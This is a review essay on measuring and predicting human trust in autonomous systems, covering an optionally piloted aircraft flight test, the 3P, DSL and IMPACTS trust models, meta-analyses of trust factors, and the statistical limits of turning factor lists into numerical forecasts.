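# From Trust Factors to Trust Predictions: Measuring and Forecasting Human Trust in Autonomous Teammates

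## Trust in autonomous teammates, and a flight test that showed the problem

A human-autonomy team is one or more people working with a machine that makes and carries out some decisions itself. Examples include a pilot watching an aircraft fly its own approach and an engineer working with a spacecraft that plans its own manoeuvres. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes teaming as a partnership in which people and systems share tasks, roles and workload and coordinate their actions. Some researchers use a stricter definition. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts a group as a human-autonomy team only if its members depend on one another to reach a common goal and the machine has its own role and considerable agency.

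The line between autonomy and ordinary automation is blurry. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses "automation" for systems that do a narrow, preprogrammed job, and "autonomy" for systems that can make decisions without human control and adapt to situations their designers did not plan for. It adds that much of the difference depends on how the user sees the system. A pilot sets a heading on an autopilot with about as little emotion as a person choosing a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. An aircraft that takes off and lands by itself, with a human ready to take over, falls somewhere between the autopilot and the drone.

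Trust matters in these teams because the human can usually overrule the machine and has to decide when. People who trust it too much stop checking it and miss its failures, which researchers call misuse, while people who trust it too little switch it off and lose its benefits, which they call disuse. Both terms come from a 1997 paper by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley.

Accident reports contain many examples of misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for at least a day before the ship ran aground. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free driving system had contributed to two fatal crashes into stationary cars. In one of the two, the NTSB also blamed alcohol, distraction and a speed about 27 mph over the limit. *GA Safety Group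 Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a safety committee's warning that, in light aviation, overreliance on autopilots can contribute to crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

Disuse is harder to explain, because a person may ignore a machine for many reasons. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, studied how pilots respond when a collision-avoidance system instructs them to climb or descend. According to FlightGlobal, pilots were correctly following the first instruction after eight seconds in only 38% of cases, and in 33% they were doing the opposite. That is far too little use of a safety system, but it isn't evidence of distrust, because startled pilots who misread the display would produce the same figures.

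### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

A safety pilot sits in an aircraft while it lands itself and can press a switch to take back the controls. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for three different things going on in that cockpit.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the same definition. The safety pilot wants to land safely, can't be sure how the autopilot will handle the next gust, and could get hurt if it handles it badly. Her trust is how far she expects the autopilot to get her down safely.

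Trustworthiness is how much an autopilot deserves trust for a given task, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. If it lands badly once in fifty attempts in a strong crosswind, a pilot's high opinion of it doesn't change that rate. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. The aim is therefore to match trust to the system's ability rather than to maximize it, so a pilot who watches a mediocre autopilot nervously trusts it about the right amount.

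Dependence is what the pilot does: she leaves the system engaged, or acts on its advice. It comes in two forms. If no warning sounds and she takes the silence to mean that all is well, that is reliance. If a warning sounds and she acts on it, that is compliance. (Many authors, Lee and See among them, use "reliance" for both.)

Trust makes people more likely to depend on a system, but other factors also affect whether they do. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still switch it off because she wants the practice, or doubt it and leave it on because she is busy with the radio. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. Its emergency system, Garmin Autoland, engaged by itself, picked an airport and landed the aircraft. The two pilots were conscious, although early reports assumed they had passed out. Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland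 Activation Was Crew Decision*, reports the operator's statement that they deliberately left the system in control, out of "conservative judgment". FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* attributes their choice to complex flying conditions. The pilots depended on the system completely, but how much they trusted it is unknown. They may have had great faith in it, or modest faith in it and even less in their own chances of flying well just then. The landing also doesn't show how trustworthy Autoland is. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, but this was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency, according to Daleo (2026) in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*.

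*Trust Us*, a paper on definitions of trust in AI, connects the attitude to the behaviour by treating the intention to rely on a system as the result of weighing trust against perceived risk. The more that seems to be at stake, the more trust a person needs to leave the machine alone, and the level they need in a given situation is their trust threshold. Suppose the safety pilot's trust in the autopilot is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She might need only 0.2 on a taxiway, so she leaves it in control. A few feet above the runway in a gusting wind, she might need 0.8, so she takes over even though her trust in it hasn't changed.

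### Explaining trust and predicting it

A factor model lists and groups the causes of trust but gives no formula for calculating a level of trust from them. For the safety pilot, the factors might include the autopilot's record, her experience with other autopilots, the wind and her workload. An engineer can use the model to see which factors to look at and often whether each one raises or lowers trust.

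A dynamic model is a formula that computes the next value of trust from its current value and the latest events. A crude one might add 0.02 after every smooth landing and subtract 0.2 after every failure, so a pilot's trust would rise from 0.70 to 0.72 after a smooth landing. This rule may well be wrong, but anyone can check it because it gives a numerical prediction of a particular person's trust at a particular moment, before anyone measures it. A useful prediction also includes a margin, such as 0.72 give or take 0.05.

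Most evidence about trust factors consists of correlations, and readers can easily mistake a good correlation for a good prediction. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). To compute it, the researcher converts each value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that quantity, multiplies each person's two numbers, and averages the products. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out a set of values is, and its square is the variance.

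The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, or how much of the spread in one quantity a straight line based on the other accounts for. "Explained" here doesn't mean "caused". Suppose a hundred pilots rate their trust in an autopilot, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Someone who knows nothing else about a pilot should guess 0.6, and will typically miss by about 0.2. If past experience with autopilots correlates with trust at *r* = 0.5, which psychologists would ordinarily call a large effect, it explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance. Using it to predict trust reduces the unexplained variance from 0.04 to 0.03, and the typical miss, which is the square root of that variance, from 0.20 to about 0.17.

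That is a small improvement. The factor is real, and a study of a hundred pilots would easily detect it, but it hardly helps predict an individual pilot's trust. To halve the typical prediction error, the correlation would have to reach about 0.87.

### Two hundred hours in an optionally piloted aircraft

A Canadian team encountered this problem in a real cockpit. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, published in March 2025, Wang, Hou and colleagues reviewed three years of test flights to trace how the crew's trust had risen and fallen. The aircraft was a Quad City Challenger 2, a small two-seater. Ribbit, a Toronto company that wants to carry freight and food to hard-to-reach places, had equipped it to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. "Optionally piloted" means that it can fly with or without someone on board. A safety pilot in the cockpit or a remote pilot at a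 ground station could disengage the autopilot and fly manually.

Between 2021 and 2023 the testers gathered about 200 hours of data with the aircraft in motion. They flew in summer and winter, and in crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the original aircraft. They did this to tune the controls, build a physics model of the aircraft, check it against its requirements and show it to visitors, not to study trust.

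After the flights, three test engineers and two test pilots who had conducted them reviewed synchronised cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs comparing the autopilot's targets with what the aircraft did. They used these to rate how much they had trusted the system and where their threshold had been, from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust). Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings as curves for sample stretches of flight and interpreted them with three existing models, 3P, DSL and IMPACTS-H.

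During taxiing, the aircraft moved slowly and predictably, trust held steady, and the threshold was very low. The pilot still sometimes took over, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would, and the pilot got impatient when the day's test had nothing to do with taxiing. The engineers watched the same behaviour and thought the system was doing what it should. Wang and colleagues draw the impatience as a rise in the pilot's threshold until it crosses the trust curve. That fits, but it stretches the idea of a threshold a long way, since the pilot did not see the taxiway as any riskier than before. If a threshold can rise for any reason, it can be used to explain every takeover after the event.

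The threshold rose steadily during takeoff, as the aircraft sped up and shook and the crew had to watch the airspeed, centreline, engine and remaining runway while listening to the radio and looking out for debris. Wind raised it further. The worst moment came just after lift-off, when the software switched from its runway rules to its climb rules. Any sudden dip of the nose raised the pilot's stress and lowered trust, even when the dip was objectively safe. Cockpit video showed the pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch through the takeoff roll and the first part of the climb. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell and settled at a new level for flight.

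Cruise was the longest and steadiest phase, so slow trends had time to show. Trust rose gradually as the crew watched the system hold its path. Wang and colleagues write that the system always outperformed the test pilot on ride comfort and precision, but they give no figures. They also think that experience with ordinary autopilots probably gave the crew some trust in the system before they first flew with it, and may have raised their expectations and therefore the threshold.

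The exception came when a pilot or the software had to rock the aircraft back and forth at a range of frequencies to build the physics model. Although the pilots knew the software had finer control, they did not trust it to make swings as large or as fast as those they accepted when they were flying.

Thresholds were highest and rose fastest during landing. The aircraft had to lose energy, which is generally harder to manage than adding it, and it moved about more as it held to a precise approach. Engine power was then cut for touchdown, which left the crew with one fewer means of control. After the aircraft left the runway, trust and threshold both returned to their taxiing levels.

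The main weakness of these curves, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody recorded trust during the flights. Participants reconstructed it later, knowing how each flight had turned out, and a person who knows that a landing went well may remember being calmer than they were.

The reconstruction is also partly circular, because the participants used clues such as the number and timing of disengagements and the pilot's precautionary body language. If a participant sees the pilot switch off the autopilot and infers that trust had dropped below the threshold, the resulting curve can't be evidence that low trust made the pilot do it. The video of the pilot's hand guarding the switch is better evidence than the curves, because the camera recorded it at the time. But a careful test pilot might guard the switch on every takeoff out of habit, so the hand's position isn't a direct measure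 of trust either.

Only five people took part, and all of them had worked on the tests. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit, which has an obvious interest in finding that crews come to trust its system. The other two are from Defence R&D Canada and the Royal Canadian Air Force. The company's trade secrets limited what they could disclose, and the paper gives no figures for how closely the participants agreed with one another. Because it covers normal operations, it provides little evidence on how far trust falls after a serious failure or how long it takes to recover. The broad ordering of the thresholds, low in taxi and highest in landing, is believable because it matches how dangerous each phase is, but the exact heights of the curves deserve much less confidence.

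Wang and colleagues conclude that factors help to interpret what crews did but "remain insufficient for generating detailed, quantitative predictions" of trust. They reached this judgement by using the models, without testing forecasts against outcomes. It is hard to see how they could have run such a test. The list of factors helps explain why an impatient pilot took over on the taxiway, but it doesn't specify how much impatience it takes or which pilot will run out of patience first. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned in 1997 that interactions between factors and large differences between individuals make the use of automation hard to predict.

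The paper ends with three recommendations. Researchers should define quantitative measures of trust, so that there is a number to predict. They should develop dynamic models, which the National Academies also called for in 2022. And they should test both under controlled conditions, using specific manoeuvres that a crew can repeat. The 200 hours of testing did not provide those conditions, because the weather, the software settings and the purpose of the flight kept changing from one test to the next. When a pilot's trust differed between two landings, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

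## What factor models contain and why they fit what people do

Wang and colleagues applied three factor models, 3P, DSL and IMPACTS-H, to their flight tests. The models divide the causes of trust differently, and a single takeover can illustrate the differences.

Suppose an autonomous aircraft takes off in gusty wind with a safety pilot on board. Just after lift-off, the software switches from its runway rules to its climb rules, and the nose dips. The dip is harmless and the software is already correcting it, but the pilot presses the disengage switch and climbs out by hand.

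### Performance, process and purpose

3P stands for performance, process and purpose, Lee and See's names for the kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the automation does, or how reliably, predictably and capably it achieves the operator's goals, now and in the past. Process is how it works, or how well its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve those goals. Purpose is why it exists, or how closely its use matches what its designers intended.

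Lee and See showed that fourteen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about trust between people, fit under these headings. In one well-known account, people trust others for their ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability falls under performance, and integrity, which means sticking to acceptable principles, falls under process. Benevolence falls under purpose, because an operator who knows what the designers meant a machine to do can believe it is there to help.

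People also reason from one kind of information to another. A pilot who has watched fifty smooth takeoffs may infer that the control software is sound without knowing anything about it. Lee and See use this to explain why trust survives some failures and collapses after others. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information and fragile when it rests on only one. The studies they cite for this are about relationships between people, so applying it to an autopilot is a reasonable guess.

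In the gusty takeoff, the dip is information about performance, and it looks bad. The pilot needs information about process to judge whether it should worry her. If she knows that the software changes its rules at lift-off, she can recognise the dip as a side effect rather than the start of a loss of control. Purpose matters if the wind is stronger than the designers planned for, because then she has good reason to take over even if the autopilot has behaved perfectly so far. Smoother software would address the first problem, better training the second and a clearly stated wind limit the third.

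Lee and See also describe the functional specificity of trust, which is how much a person's trust varies with the abilities of a machine's individual functions or modes. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity would trust the climb software less after the dip and the cruise software as much as before, while a pilot whose trust has low specificity would trust the whole aircraft less.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

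3P mostly describes the machine and does little to explain why two pilots in the same aircraft might react differently. DSL, which stands for dispositional, situational and learned trust, addresses those differences directly. Hoff and Bashir (2015) proposed these three layers in a review also called *Trust in Automation*, which covered 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. To be included, a paper had to report an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and measure how trust, or behaviour related to trust, varied with another variable.

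Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty and the person's workload. Learned trust comes from experience. *More Than a Feeling*, an article on trust in robots, draws on later work by the psychologist Kraus to divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person has before using a particular system, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use.

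The pilot who took over may be wary of machines in general. She may have had too much to do in the seconds after lift-off, with little height to recover from a mistake. Or she may have seen the nose dip on earlier flights and learned to expect trouble. An airline could address these possible causes by choosing different pilots, relieving her of radio duties during takeoff, or letting her practise until she has seen many dips end harmlessly.

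The wind's effect is harder to classify. DSL treats the wind as a cause of lower situational trust, but it may have raised her trust threshold instead. She would end up with her hand on the switch in either case, so her action doesn't show which explanation is right.

People who are more disposed to trust automation sometimes catch more of its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say the idea needs more research. They also note, from work on trust between people, that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops. If that holds for machines,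 the pilot's general wariness should affect her trust more on her first flight than on her fiftieth.

### IMPACTS and its homeostasis version

IMPACTS comes from the Defence Research and Development Canada group of Ming Hou, who co-wrote the flight-test paper. The model lists seven things a system must do to earn trust, so it is aimed more at designers than at psychologists. *IMPACT* (Hou, 2020) presented an earlier version with six elements. It had predictability and agility where the 2021 version has performance and adaptivity, and it left out security. *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) kept the list of seven.

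| Element | What the system must do | What an investigator could ask about the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Act in line with the person's intentions and values | Did the software put a safe climb ahead of holding its planned path? |
| Measurability | Behave in ways that people can observe, measure and check for patterns | Could the pilot compare the pitch the software was aiming for with the actual pitch? |
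| Performance | Work reliably, robustly and predictably | Did the nose dip on earlier takeoffs? |
| Adaptivity | Adjust to changes in the situation, the task and the person's state | Did the software allow for the gusts, or for how busy she was? |
| Communication | Exchange information with the person in both directions | Did it announce the change of rules? |
| Transparency | Explain itself at a time and in a form the person can use | Could she tell at a glance why the nose went down? |
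| Security | Stay safe from accidents and attacks | Could a jammed sensor have caused the dip? |

As the table shows, the main strength of IMPACTS is that almost every question leads to something an engineer could change. The list leaves out a pilot's temperament and past experience, except as things the machine should adapt to.

Hou writes that a large military exercise validated the seven elements. In that exercise, experts gave favourable feedback on a decision aid for weapon engagement built around the model. This suggests that the list is useful for design, but it doesn't show that each element raises trust, or by how much.

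Hou's later version, IMPACTS homeostasis, is more ambitious. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady, and Hou wants a "trust management system" to do the same for trust. Its central component, a comparator, compares the operator's trust with the trust the system deserves. When the gap goes outside set limits, the comparator requests "trust repair" from another part of the software, which works out what went wrong and chooses a response.

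Suppose the pilot's trust after the dip is 0.5, the autopilot deserves 0.8, and the designers allow a gap of up to 0.1. The actual gap of 0.3 exceeds the limit, so the system responds, perhaps by explaining the change of rules and announcing the next one in advance. If her trust were 0.9 and the autopilot deserved 0.6, the response would have to lower her trust. Hou's example is a ground robot that arrives late because it has lost its GPS signal. It apologises, explains the delay, promises earlier warning next time and suggests that the operator drive it by hand until the signal returns.

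All of this requires measuring the operator's trust and the trust the robot deserves on the same scale. To calculate the operator's trust, Hou would start with a dispositional value obtained before the mission, then adjust it for the situation and for any difference between what the robot did and what the operator expected. To calculate deserved trust, the system would start with how trustworthy the operator thinks the robot is, then correct that figure using the robot's assessment of itself. Hou gives no formula for combining these inputs.

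The calculation of deserved trust seems the weaker of the two. A robot that overrates its own ability would set the figure too high, and the comparator would then push the operator towards overtrust while appearing to work correctly. The calculation also starts from the operator's own opinion, which is odd because the comparison is meant to detect when that opinion is wrong.

In 2024 Hou listed building and evaluating a prototype as future work, along with simulations and field trials. No evaluation of a working prototype appears to have been published since. Wang and colleagues applied IMPACTS-H only after their flights, so no comparator ran in the cockpit.

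### What the pooled experiments found

A model can list a factor that has little effect on trust. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers use meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into an average effect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 usable correlations between trust and some factor. Eleven supplied 47 comparisons between groups, such as people who worked with a reliable robot and those who worked with an unreliable one. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation in general, with 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 group comparisons from 30 studies.

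Both teams compare two groups by dividing the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. Hancock and colleagues call the result *d*, and Schaefer and colleagues use a similar measure called *g*. If pilots' trust ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.71 means that one group's average is about 0.14 higher than the other's. If the ratings are also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the higher group would trust the machine more than a randomly chosen person from the lower group about 69% of the time.

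| Factors related to | Robots: correlation (Hancock and colleagues) | Robots: group difference | Automation: correlation (Schaefer and colleagues) | Automation: group difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything studied | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few results | too few results |

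Factors relating to the machine have the strongest relationship with trust in every column. In the robot studies, performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, compared with 0.03 for attributes such as the robot's personality or resemblance to a human. The group comparisons also showed a larger effect for performance (0.71) than for attributes (0.47), but the performance figure is based on only two studies.

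The person may matter more than the correlations suggest. The −0.02 for robots comes from two studies, one with an effect near zero and the other with a strongly negative one, and Hancock and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of research. For automation, personal factors look minor in the correlations, but in the group comparisons their effect is almost as large as the machine's, at 0.49 against 0.53, possibly because the two sets of studies looked at different personal factors. There is even less evidence on the environment. The text of the 2011 paper treats the correlation of 0.11 as indistinguishable from zero, but the table gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.20, which just excludes zero.

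Hancock's group has updated these results several times. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) kept the division into human, robot and context factors and found more factors with significant effects in each category. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, which compares the reviews, robot factors still had larger effects than human ones in the update, but some human factors now had effects too, including satisfaction with the interaction. Satisfaction is a doubtful cause of trust, because people who already trust a robot are probably more satisfied with it.

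*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) attributes much larger numbers to the 2021 update, including a correlation of 0.60 between robot performance and trust, compared with 0.34. The original tables are worth checking before building a model on the higher figure.

The same group then turned to AI. *Trust in AI* (Hancock, 2021), a talk about that meta-analysis, reported that reliability remained critical but called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare". There is far more research on trust between people. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 2,185 effects from 338 studies of it. Those results may suggest ideas about trust in machines, but they don't measure it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable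 an AI system is and how much its users trust it. That supports including process and transparency in the models, though apparently not as a cure for distrust.

An average effect like these shows that a factor is associated with trust across a range of machines, tasks and people, and whether the association is positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval for robot performance in the 2011 correlations runs from 0.25 to 0.43, so chance is a poor explanation. If experimenters also randomly assigned people to a reliable or an unreliable robot, the difference in trust shows that reliability affects trust, at least on average. An engineer with money for one improvement therefore has some reason to fix the nose dip before giving the autopilot a friendlier voice.

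The correlations behind these averages vary a lot. Hancock and colleagues estimated that sampling error, or chance differences in who took part in each study, accounted for only about 5% of that variation. The rest may reflect real differences between robots, tasks or methods, although they caution that a small collection of studies can also produce a figure like this. Almost all the studies measured trust once, by asking people after they had interacted with the robot. The results therefore describe how much people trusted it at the end, with little information on how that trust developed.

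### Why the explanations work so well

Factor models interpret behaviour well partly because they cover most of the causes that experiments have found. This coverage is expected, since researchers built the models from those findings. Hoff and Bashir, for example, sorted 127 studies into layers. Still, an investigator who works through the model will probably notice every major cause, while people who rely on intuition often miss one. An engineer using intuition to explain the gusty takeoff might think only of the dip and forget that the pilot was also handling the radio.

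The models also separate causes of trust that call for different actions. Hancock and colleagues point out that designers can directly change a robot's performance and attributes. Designers can't change a pilot's temperament, but an airline can change the pilot's training and workload. Changing these factors doesn't guarantee that the resulting trust is deserved. Hancock warned in the 2021 talk that people could use the group's model to increase trust even in malevolent systems.

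Finally, the categories are broad enough to apply to almost any episode, including ones far from aviation. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, an armed ground robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it in dangerous situations. In 3P terms, its performance was poor. In DSL terms, soldiers who had only heard about the malfunctions would have had low initial learned trust, and the danger of combat would have lowered their situational trust. An engineer using IMPACTS would start with performance and transparency and try to stop the unexpected movements or at least explain them.

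These explanations are plausible, and together they are more complete than "the soldiers didn't like the robot". They are also easy to produce once the outcome is known. If the pilot in the gusty takeoff had left the autopilot on, an investigator could have explained that equally well by citing her long experience with autopilots and the system's good record.

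## Why a list of factors does not yield a number

Suppose an engineer wants to calculate how much the safety pilot trusts the autopilot ten seconds after the nose dips during the gusty takeoff. He knows the autopilot's record, the strength of the wind, how many hours she has flown with other autopilots and how busy the radio is. He also has a factor model that includes all of these. To calculate a number, he has to guess how the factors combine, what units to measure them in, how much each one counts during a takeoff, and how fast trust changes when a factor changes, because the model doesn't specify any of this.

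### From a list to a calculation

Suppose we score an autopilot 0.9 for reliability, because it nearly always flies well, and 0.2 for transparency, because it never explains itself. If strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, we could average the scores and predict that the pilot's trust will be 0.55. If the pilot needs both, we could multiply them and predict 0.18. Both rules fit the factor model, because under either one trust goes up when reliability or transparency goes up. But if the pilot switches the autopilot off when her trust is below 0.5, averaging predicts that she will leave it on and multiplying predicts that she will switch it off.

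Some factors are also hard to score because they have no unit. Reliability can be measured in failures per hundred takeoffs and wind in knots, but transparency and a general wariness of machines have no such measure. A questionnaire can rate each of them from 1 to 7, but a step on one scale may not equal a step on the other, and even on the same scale, the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 5 to 6.

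Researchers who study mental workload have the same difficulty. de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, point out that it has no SI unit like the metre or the kilogram. They compare it with physical work, where the force needed to lift a box can be measured, but how hard the lift is depends on the lifter's fitness and training. Likewise, the engineer can measure how many degrees the nose dipped, but the effect on trust depends on the person in the seat.

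Some factors also overlap. In *Framing Factors*, Cameron, Aitken and colleagues (2015) examined the 33 factors that Hancock and colleagues listed in 2011 as influences on trust in robots. The list has one entry for a robot's behaviour and separate entries for its dependability, failure rate and false alarms, which are all behaviour. It also lists the operator's workload separately from task complexity and the need to multitask, which experimenters use to create workload. If the engineer adds up all three, he counts the busy radio three times.

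Predicting trust also requires a weight for each factor in the task at hand. On the taxiway, the Ribbit pilot's impatience mattered more than anything the autopilot did wrong, but we wouldn't expect the same just above the runway in a crosswind. A meta-analysis gives an average over many tasks, and because the underlying correlations vary so much, the right weight for one aircraft could be far from that average.

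Experiments don't always isolate the weight of a single factor either. Cameron and colleagues discuss a series of experiments by Lee and Moray in which volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, by hand or with automatic controls, while keeping a log. The experimenters introduced faults, which were evidence that the plant or its controls were unreliable but also gave the volunteers more to do. If trust drops after a fault, some of the drop may come from the extra work, so a weight for "failures" taken from these experiments would include some unknown effect of workload.

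Finally, the engineer needs to know how fast trust changes. Lee and Moray's volunteers lost trust quickly when the automation performed badly and had to rebuild it afterwards. Knowing that failures lower trust and successes raise it is not enough to predict how long rebuilding takes. Suppose the pilot's trust falls by 0.2 after the dip. She needs ten smooth takeoffs to recover if each restores 0.02, but four if each restores 0.05.

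The order of events may matter too. In another experiment that Cameron and colleagues describe, people rated their trust in a robot every 25 seconds while controlling it, then filled in a questionnaire. Events at the beginning and end of the run had too much influence on the questionnaire answers. Two flights with the same wind and the same number of failures could therefore end with different ratings depending on when the failures happened, which a single score for "failure rate" doesn't capture.

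The pooled correlations can't supply the missing rate, because almost all the studies behind them measured trust only once.

### How one factor can explain opposite outcomes

Wang and colleagues noted that experience with ordinary autopilots may have raised both the Ribbit crew's trust and their threshold. Both effects are plausible, but together they can explain anything a pilot does.

Suppose a pilot who has never used an autopilot has a trust of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55, so she leaves the system on. If a thousand hours of experience add 0.10 to her trust and 0.05 to her threshold, they become 0.70 and 0.60, and she still leaves it on. But she takes over if the same experience adds 0.05 to her trust and 0.15 to her threshold, because they become 0.65 and 0.70. Her action depends on the sizes of both effects, and the list of factors shows only their directions.

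Experience can therefore explain either a takeover or its absence, so no flight could be evidence against the explanation. Collecting more takeovers wouldn't solve this problem, because a takeover shows at most that trust was below the threshold. It doesn't show the level of trust or the level of the threshold.

Workload can also explain opposite outcomes. Cameron and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai's group with a remotely controlled rescue robot, in which people under less mental load trusted the robot more. They also cite a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people rely on automation more when they pay less attention to it. A pilot who is busy with the radio may therefore trust the autopilot less and depend on it more, so workload could explain her behavior whether or not she takes over.

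Even errors don't always affect trust in the same way. According to Cameron and colleagues, some studies found that people liked and trusted a robot more when it made errors, while others found that errors lowered trust. They also criticize the 2011 list for including factors such as self-confidence and demographics without considering exactly how they affect trust.

A model can reasonably include a factor that has opposite effects in different conditions, and a model that allowed only one direction might well be false. But a useful model has to specify in advance which conditions produce which effect, and the lists mostly don't.

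### How much one correlation narrows a prediction

The engineer might try to predict trust from the numbers in the meta-analyses. Suppose the correlation of 0.34 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it also holds for his autopilot. Suppose also that pilots rate their trust from 0 to 100, and that their ratings are roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

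If he knows nothing about a particular pilot, he should predict 50. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so his 95% range is 50 ± 39, or 11 to 89.

Then he learns how well the autopilot has performed for this pilot. Since the correlation explains 0.34² of the variance, the typical error shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

√(1 − 0.34²) = √0.884 ≈ 0.94

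The standard deviation of his errors falls from 20 to about 18.8, and the range narrows from ±39 to ±37. If the autopilot performed one standard deviation better than average, his prediction rises by 0.34 × 20, or about 7 points, to 57, with a range from 20 to 94. That range includes both pilots who would barely let the autopilot taxi and pilots who would let it do nearly anything.

Even a correlation as strong as 0.60, the disputed figure for robot performance, would narrow the range only to ±31.

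The calculation also assumed figures that the engineer would have to collect in practice. A correlation has no units, so to convert it into points of trust he needs the average and standard deviation of trust among his own pilots, and of performance on his own aircraft. Once he had collected the data for these, he could estimate the relationship for his aircraft directly, without the pooled figure.

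### Why several factors may not do much better

An engineer with a list of factors can combine several weak predictors of trust into a strong one if each adds something new. But reliability and predictability, for example, probably rise and fall together, so someone who already knows how reliable an autopilot is learns little more from how predictable it is.

The simplest case shows how much this matters. Suppose the engineer has *k* factors, each of which correlates with trust at *r*, and any two of which correlate with each other at *c*. If he adds them up with the best possible weights, they explain this share of the variance in trust:

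*R*² = *kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

With *r* = 0.34 and the same pilots as before, the 95% ranges come out as follows.

| Correlation between the factors (*c*) | One factor | Two factors | Seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±37 | ±34 | ±17 |
| 0.5 | ±37 | ±36 | ±35 |
| 0.8 | ±37 | ±37 | ±36 |

Seven unrelated factors would cut the original range of ±39 by more than half, but seven factors that correlate with each other at 0.5 would barely improve on one. A meta-analysis that averages each factor separately would report the same seven correlations with trust in both cases. The overlaps that Cameron and colleagues found suggest that the lower rows are more realistic, but the averages alone can't show this.

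A researcher can fill this gap by measuring all the factors in the same people doing the same task, then estimating the weights, which would turn the list into a formula. Because the weights might partly reflect the peculiarities of the people in the study, the researcher would have to check the formula on held-out data, meaning data not used to estimate the weights. Unless the study followed people over time, the formula would still not show how fast trust changes.

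### Models that cover more and models that predict more

Poornikoo and Øvergård (2023), in *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences*, compared factor models with models that calculate trust. They argued that researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other systems, had paid too little attention to what makes a model good and how to tell which of two models is better. They proposed criteria for judging models, adopted a method for applying them and used both to evaluate existing models of trust in automation. Poornikoo's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), describes the criteria as a way to assess how scientifically credible models are relative to each other.

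They found that conceptual models, which include factor models, give valuable insight into what causes trust but are hard to test, because researchers struggle to turn the ideas in them into things they can measure. Computational models are easier to test and predict better, but each one covers only some of the causes and explains less. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, likewise note that most existing models of how trust changes are conceptual, and that many have parts that are hard to measure.

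The finding that computational models "predict better" than a list of factors does not show that the models are accurate. A list predicts no number at all, so even a formula that predicts trust badly improves on it.

For every factor in a formula, the engineer has to measure an input and estimate at least one parameter from data. A formula with all 33 factors from 2011 would need 33 weights, and letting every pair of factors interact would add another 528. The five people in the Ribbit study could not provide nearly enough data to estimate them all, and neither could a hundred pilots who each gave one rating. The engineer will probably keep a few inputs, such as recent successes and failures, and leave out others, such as temperament and wind.

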